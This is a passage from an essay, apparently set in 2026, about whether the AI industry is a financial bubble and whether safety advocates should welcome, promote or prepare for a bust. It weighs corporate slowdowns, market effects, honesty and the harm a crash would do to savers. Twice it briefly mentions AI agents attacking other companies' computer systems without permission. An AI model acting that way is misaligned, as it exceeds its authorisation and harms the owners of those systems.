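| Evidence | If the company chose to slow down | If a shortage forced it |
|---|---|---|
| Funding just before the decision | It could still raise money on good terms | It had failed to raise money, or raised less than planned |
| Rented chips | It keeps them and uses them differently | It gives them up or sublets them |
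| Finished models | It holds some back and loses sales | It releases them quickly |
| Safety staff | It adds more | It lays some off |
| Restart | It waits for safety results even when it has money | It restarts when money arrives |

Restraint is most convincing when it costs a company money. *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* (Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026) reports that in the week before October 2, as markets were becoming more uncertain, safety concerns led OpenAI to scrap its plans to release its Astra model. A company that was merely short of cash would have wanted to start selling the model. But OpenAI had a version of Astra on the market by mid-November, so it gave up weeks of sales at most.

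OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is harder to interpret. Altman attributed it to the work needed on safety and alignment, and said the company was under no pressure to sell shares (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). But a company losing as much money as OpenAI might have had to accept a disappointing price, which could also explain the decision. The safety explanation would be much stronger if OpenAI's bankers had told it in September that investors would pay well.

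A lack of cash almost certainly didn't cause the delay Anthropic announced on November 30, less than two weeks after its record share sale. A lack of chips is more plausible. Nick Patience, a technology analyst, cites a survey in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 percent of those using ChatGPT. A developer that can't meet demand can earn more by moving chips from training to serving customers, so postponing a training run may cost it little.

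The Paper's *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (2026) reports a related suggestion from Axios that pacing could improve Anthropic's finances by reducing its compute spending. In the short run, pacing would save money only on compute the company hasn't yet committed to rent. For chips it must pay for anyway, the relevant question is whether it gave them to customers or to safety researchers.

The reason for a later delay could be harder to judge. Patience reports that Anthropic may cancel its contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline, and that its contract with Nscale depends largely on financing that nobody has found. The two contracts make up about 9 percent of Anthropic's compute commitments. If that capacity never arrives, Anthropic might have to postpone a training run whether or not it has safety concerns.

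Anthropic's first quarterly report as a public company should help, because investors will be able to see how much of the compute due over the next year is in service. The outside evaluators now working inside the company could find out more if the company also let them see its compute plans and fundraising. They could then compare when managers decided to wait with when those managers learned that chips or money would be late.

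## Whether safety advocates should welcome or promote talk of a bubble

Safety advocates have good reason to prepare for a bust, and they can honestly call AI companies overvalued if they think so. Promoting talk of a bubble in order to slow AI is much harder to defend, because advocates probably can't influence credit markets and nobody knows whether a resulting slowdown would make AI safer.

### Hoping, preparing, describing and promoting

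A person can hope for a bust without trying to cause one, or prepare for a bust while hoping it never comes. An analyst may say there is a bubble simply because prices look too high, but someone who promotes the idea because it might slow AI wants others to believe it whether or not it is true.

Someone can welcome a financial collapse in AI while doubting that AI is a bubble. *Is AI a house of cards*, from the newsletter The Real AI, gives about even odds that AI capable of taking everyone's jobs will arrive this decade, and concludes that AI probably isn't a bubble. But it also says that AI's finances could collapse if something disrupted the companies' plans, such as a strike or local opposition to a data center, and that the extra time would be welcome.

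### Ellen's window of opportunity

Remmelt Ellen, who works with activists trying to restrict AI companies, has made the fullest case for using a crash. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), Ellen argues that a crash would leave executives distracted and short of money, so they would struggle to resist a coordinated push for restrictions. Ellen also expects that journalists would turn against the companies and the public would be angry about the waste. Ellen would rather campaign during a crash than wait for a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to alarm everyone, because by the time one happens AI might be far more capable and people might already have died.

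Ellen had suggested one such rule in an August 2024 forum discussion, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*. Developers would have to design each model for specified uses, and independent auditors would check the safety tests before release.

Ellen accepts that warnings about powerful AI would fail to persuade people after a crash. The push would therefore have to come from a broad coalition of artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists, religious groups and others, each with its own complaint about AI companies. It might also need civil disobedience. Ellen thinks the AI safety community is bad at coalition-building and civil disobedience, and wants donors to fund organizers outside the community before a crash.

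The replies were mostly skeptical. Seth Herd complained that the post didn't explain how anyone would use a crash. Knight Lee expected larger companies to buy the failed ones, customers to keep using AI, and only the investors to be outraged. Mitchell Porter pointed out that Google has plenty of money and that Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic.

Vladimir Nesov argued that, because of an oversupply of compute, a crash would hurt cloud companies more than developers. Ellen made the most important concession in reply, agreeing that compute would become cheap. This worried Ellen because researchers no longer under pressure to release products could use it to invent more efficient kinds of AI. Ellen also accepted that a crash alone wouldn't stop the companies.

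Financial crises sometimes lead to binding laws. The United States tightened its accounting rules in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, and its banking rules in 2010. But those laws dealt mainly with the practices that had lost people money. After an AI bust, Congress would probably turn first to loans and investor protection, and might never regulate the training of dangerous models.

A crash would also weaken lobbying less than Ellen suggests, because the richest companies would survive it. Suppose a hyperscaler spends $200 million a year on lobbying and political campaigns. That is less than 0.3 percent of what Amazon spent on property and equipment in a single quarter of 2026, so a hyperscaler trying to save money would have little reason to cut it.

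Events in 2026 happened in a different order from the one Ellen planned for. The best political opening came in September, when AI agents had attacked other companies' systems and the heads of several developers called for a slowdown. It led to a voluntary accord but no binding federal limits on AI development. The November elections then pushed AI shares down, so politics damaged the industry's finances before any crash could weaken its lobbying.

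### Welcoming a bust for other reasons

The software engineer Stephen Diehl wants a bust because he thinks it would improve AI. In *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*, he describes language models as useful but limited tools, and talk of AGI as a new religion that justifies enormous waste. He argues that a crash would leave behind cheap data centers, open models and published research, which small teams could use to solve particular problems for paying customers. Engineers would have to be efficient because they couldn't just buy more chips.

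Diehl also thought AI progress was stalling, which the advances of 2026 have disproved. His argument about waste doesn't depend on that claim, though it is weaker if the spending produces much better models.

Safety advocates should be wary of the future Diehl describes. More efficient methods and cheap hardware would let more developers approach the frontier, and a government would find it harder to watch hundreds of small teams than six large companies. But if those teams built narrow tools and nobody was still racing toward AGI, Diehl and safety advocates might both be satisfied.

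### Why many worriers bet on AI

Many people who fear AI expect it to be extremely profitable. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged them to turn their fears into predictions that people could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that worriers have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares or taking a job at Anthropic and being paid partly in stock. Some recommend options that pay off only if the whole stock market rises fast.

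In Yglesias's account, the worriers believe that AI will become transformative and that this could lead to human extinction. The first belief matters far more to an investor. Suppose the chance of extinction is *x*, and that if people survive, a portfolio of AI shares will be worth *A* and a portfolio of other shares *B*. Money is useless to the dead, so AI shares are the better choice when

(1 − *x*)*A* > (1 − *x*)*B*

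Because the factor (1 − *x*) cancels, two people who agree about *A* and *B* should choose the same portfolio, even if one puts *x* at 5 percent and the other at 85 percent. As Yglesias says, the opposite of the safety view in financial terms is that AI is all a bubble.

Most safety advocates would find it awkward to promote talk of a bubble, because they would be arguing against their own forecasts and often their own investments. A bust would also shrink the donations that pay for much safety research, since many donors hold AI stocks.

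### Could advocates move the market?

The market's reaction to Amodei's call for a slowdown gives a rough upper limit on how much advocates could move stock prices. He made the call over the weekend before Monday, September 14, 2026, and other AI executives supported him. That Monday, Nvidia closed down 3.3 percent and its competitor AMD 4 percent, but a fund tracking the Nasdaq lost only 0.5 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

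Shares in some of the largest AI spenders rose that morning, with Alphabet up almost 2 percent and Microsoft up 1.6 percent (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that if progress slowed, hyperscalers could stop building and collect the returns on what they already had. Investors were also worried that day about oil, which had passed $108 a barrel, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds, which had touched 5 percent.

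If the people who run the leading AI companies could move Nvidia's share price by about 3 percent at most, outside advocates would move it by much less. The executives were also saying that AI was too powerful, which is close to the opposite of calling it a bubble.

Larger shocks have had limited effects on funding. *Duel of the Market Fates* (Siegler, 2026) attributes the market's swings in the month after Anthropic filed to go public to earnings reports, the election, Anthropic's share sale and turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November. By mid-November, Nvidia had lost nearly 40 percent of its value since October, but Anthropic still raised a record sum from stock investors.

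Lenders have also heard the bubble argument many times. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites a February 2026 survey in which fund managers' concern about overinvestment reached a record. AI companies then borrowed $113 billion in June alone.

If a campaign persuaded lenders to charge an extra tenth of a percentage point on all $599 billion of AI debt estimated for 2026, borrowers would pay about $600 million more a year. That is 0.04 percent of what the six largest hyperscalers could invest in 2027. Neoclouds would bear most of the burden, while the frontier developers with the most cash would barely be affected.

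A credible law would affect lenders much more than commentary would, as Asian banks' reaction to the new American chip rules showed. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) opposes a pause partly on the grounds that markets are easily frightened and a pause would probably cause an AI winter. This may be exaggerated, but if it is even partly right, advocates who want to reduce investment can do so by openly campaigning for limits on AI.

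### Honesty, and who would pay

An advocate who expects AI to transform the economy but tells people it is a bubble is lying to them. Making that claim about a listed company to move its share price may also be illegal. People already suspect AI companies of exaggerating AI's dangers to raise their valuations. If advocates were caught exaggerating the bubble to lower those valuations, people would likewise distrust their warnings about AI risk, even if no bust followed.

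People who warn of an AI bubble often have mixed motives. They may sincerely believe that AI shares are overpriced and also hope that saying so could slow AI. They can speak honestly by giving their real reasons for the belief and disclosing both that hope and any investment that would gain from a fall in share prices.

A bust would hurt many more people than AI investors. Ramzanali recounts that after the dot-com crash, 200,000 people in Silicon Valley lost their jobs and seven in ten American 401(k) retirement accounts lost at least a fifth of their value. An AI bust of similar magnitude could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth. If it spread to banks and insurers, the damage could be closer to that of 2008, when nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs.

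Yglesias thinks people overstate how much the economy depends on AI construction, because workers and money would move to other uses if it stopped. His argument is more convincing for a gradual decline than for a sudden crash, because in a crash people lose their jobs before new ones appear.

Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone would have to weigh savers' losses against the effect on that risk. Suppose a campaign raised the chance of a bust by a tenth of a percentage point. If a bust would cost households $20 trillion, their expected loss from the campaign would be $20 billion. In the earlier estimates based on Gan's scenario, a long credit squeeze lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 71 percent if safety research kept its share of compute, but raised it to 79 percent if that share halved. If a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, the campaign would save about 320,000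 lives on average in the first case and cause about as many deaths in the second.

Those numbers come from an illustrative model, so nobody should rely on their size. But they show why the direction of the effect matters so much. An advocate can't control whether companies cut safety research in a bust. It is very hard to justify imposing large and fairly certain losses on workers and savers when the benefit could easily turn out to be a harm.

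### Allies who deny the danger

By promoting talk of a bubble, safety advocates would side with people who dismiss the advocates' main concern. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Matthew Scherer argues that policymakers should reject the idea of an imminent AI revolution. He criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders for meeting Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, and says that accepting the industry's premise lets the industry set the terms of debate.

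Scherer reasonably wants to protect workers and retirees from a crash, but he also claims that language models are often counterproductive where accuracy matters and that AI has produced no measurable productivity gain. AI does a growing share of Anthropic's research work, which is hard to reconcile with these claims. A safety advocate who promoted Scherer's whole argument would be telling legislators that AI is too weak to need the limits the advocate wants.

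Cooperation on a particular measure is easier. Scherer notes that Sanders, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Yudkowsky all support a moratorium on building data centers, though for different reasons. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) dismisses extinction by 2030 as an absurd fantasy but thinks AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks. He and a safety advocate could support the same law on testing or liability, as long as neither had to endorse the other's forecast.

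### The cost of being wrong

In August 2024, Ellen put the chance of a large, lasting fall in AI investment within five years at 80 percent or more. That forecast runs until August 2029. In a post in the series *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (2025), Ellen also urged people to mobilize quickly for a crash in 2025, which didn't come.

Ellen also bet $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026 with an experienced trader named Marcus, who is not the critic Gary Marcus. As Remmelt and Marcus explain in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Ellen would win if two of three things happened:

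- OpenAI's annual revenue in 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Ramzanali puts the two developers' 2025 revenue at $13 billion and $4 billion, and both earned far more in 2026, so Ellen can't win. Ellen had planned to give any winnings to a movement organizer, and later lowered the estimated chance of winning to one in eight, which meant that Ellen expected to lose money on the bet. Publishing the terms was still a good way to make a prediction that turned out wrong, because the loss was a known sum and anyone can check the result. A campaign that told the public every few months that the crash was coming would lose more trust, and nobody could say when it had failed.

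The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If advocates convinced people that AI was an empty bubble and it then advanced quickly, those people would be less prepared than if they had heard nothing.

By late 2026, informed people could still disagree about whether there was a bubble. In *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?*, Thompson (2026) notes that Nvidia's shares cost less than 13 times its earnings, while some dot-com companies had traded at several hundred times theirs. The rent for an H100 had risen more than 50 percent since the previous December. But he doesn't think it's hard to argue that there was a bubble, since Huang's resignation, costlier borrowing, slower revenue growth and the election were compounding one another.

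### How to say both things

AI companies can be overvalued even if AI is dangerous. *The Two AIs* gives the example of a bubble that bursts in 2027, followed by AGI by 2030. A company's shares can also be overpriced just when its technology is most alarming. Suppose investors value a developer at $1 trillion. It has a 30 percent chance of building extremely powerful AI, which would make it worth $2 trillion, and otherwise it is worth $300 billion. Its expected value is $810 billion, so the shares are overpriced, but a 30 percent chance of extremely powerful AI is still a good reason to regulate it.

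The two claims conflict only if the reason for calling the company overvalued is that AI doesn't work. An advocate who believes both could say:

> Some AI companies may be worth much less than investors are paying, because competition could hold down their profits and many have borrowed heavily. A fall in their share prices would be weak evidence of how powerful AI will become. AI agents have already attacked computer systems without permission, and nobody knows how to control much stronger ones reliably. We want limits on their development whether markets rise or fall. If models stopped improving even though developers had plenty of chips, we would conclude that the danger was further away.

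The last sentence matters because it commits the speaker to changing course on the right kind of evidence, which offers some protection against the temptation to explain away a bust. An advocate who has no opinion about share prices can leave out the first sentence.

### Preparing for a bust that may not come

Legislation takes time to draft, and Ramzanali warns that in a crisis Congress tends to drop broad reforms in favor of whatever it can pass quickly. He therefore wants lawmakers to debate their response before a crash. His proposals include turning stranded data centers into a public cloud, paying for AI research that companies abandon, and separating the ownership of AI models from the ownership of data centers. He opposes bailouts and thinks any financial relief should bring public benefits such as government ownership stakes.

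None of Ramzanali's eight main proposals is a limit on training more powerful models, so safety advocates would have to write one themselves. They could draft a fixed cap on research compute, safety conditions for any public rescue, and a clause reserving part of the public cloud for safety research. His separation rule could help too, because a developer that had to buy all its compute from other companies would find it harder to hide how much it used. Most of these drafts would be just as useful after a serious AI incident as after a crash.

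Safety organizations can also build up reserves. Suppose one spends $5 million a year and its donations fall by 44 percent, as the grants did in the earlier example of a foundation with AI stocks. It would be short $2.2 million a year, so $4.4 million in cash or short-term government bonds would cover the shortfall for two years.

An organization that expects AI to automate its own research in 2027 has less reason to hold reserves, since money saved for 2028 might be spent too late to matter. It could keep six months of spending in reserve and ask a donor to promise more if AI stocks fell by, say, half. The donor would need to hold enough money outside AI investments to keep the promise.

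Planning to hire researchers costs a nonprofit very little. It can decide now which skills it lacks, whom it would approach and how much it could pay, so that it can make offers within weeks of a round of layoffs. If no crash comes, the same plan will help it fill ordinary vacancies. It could also ask developers to let outside researchers study their unreleased models, which would make its new hires more useful.
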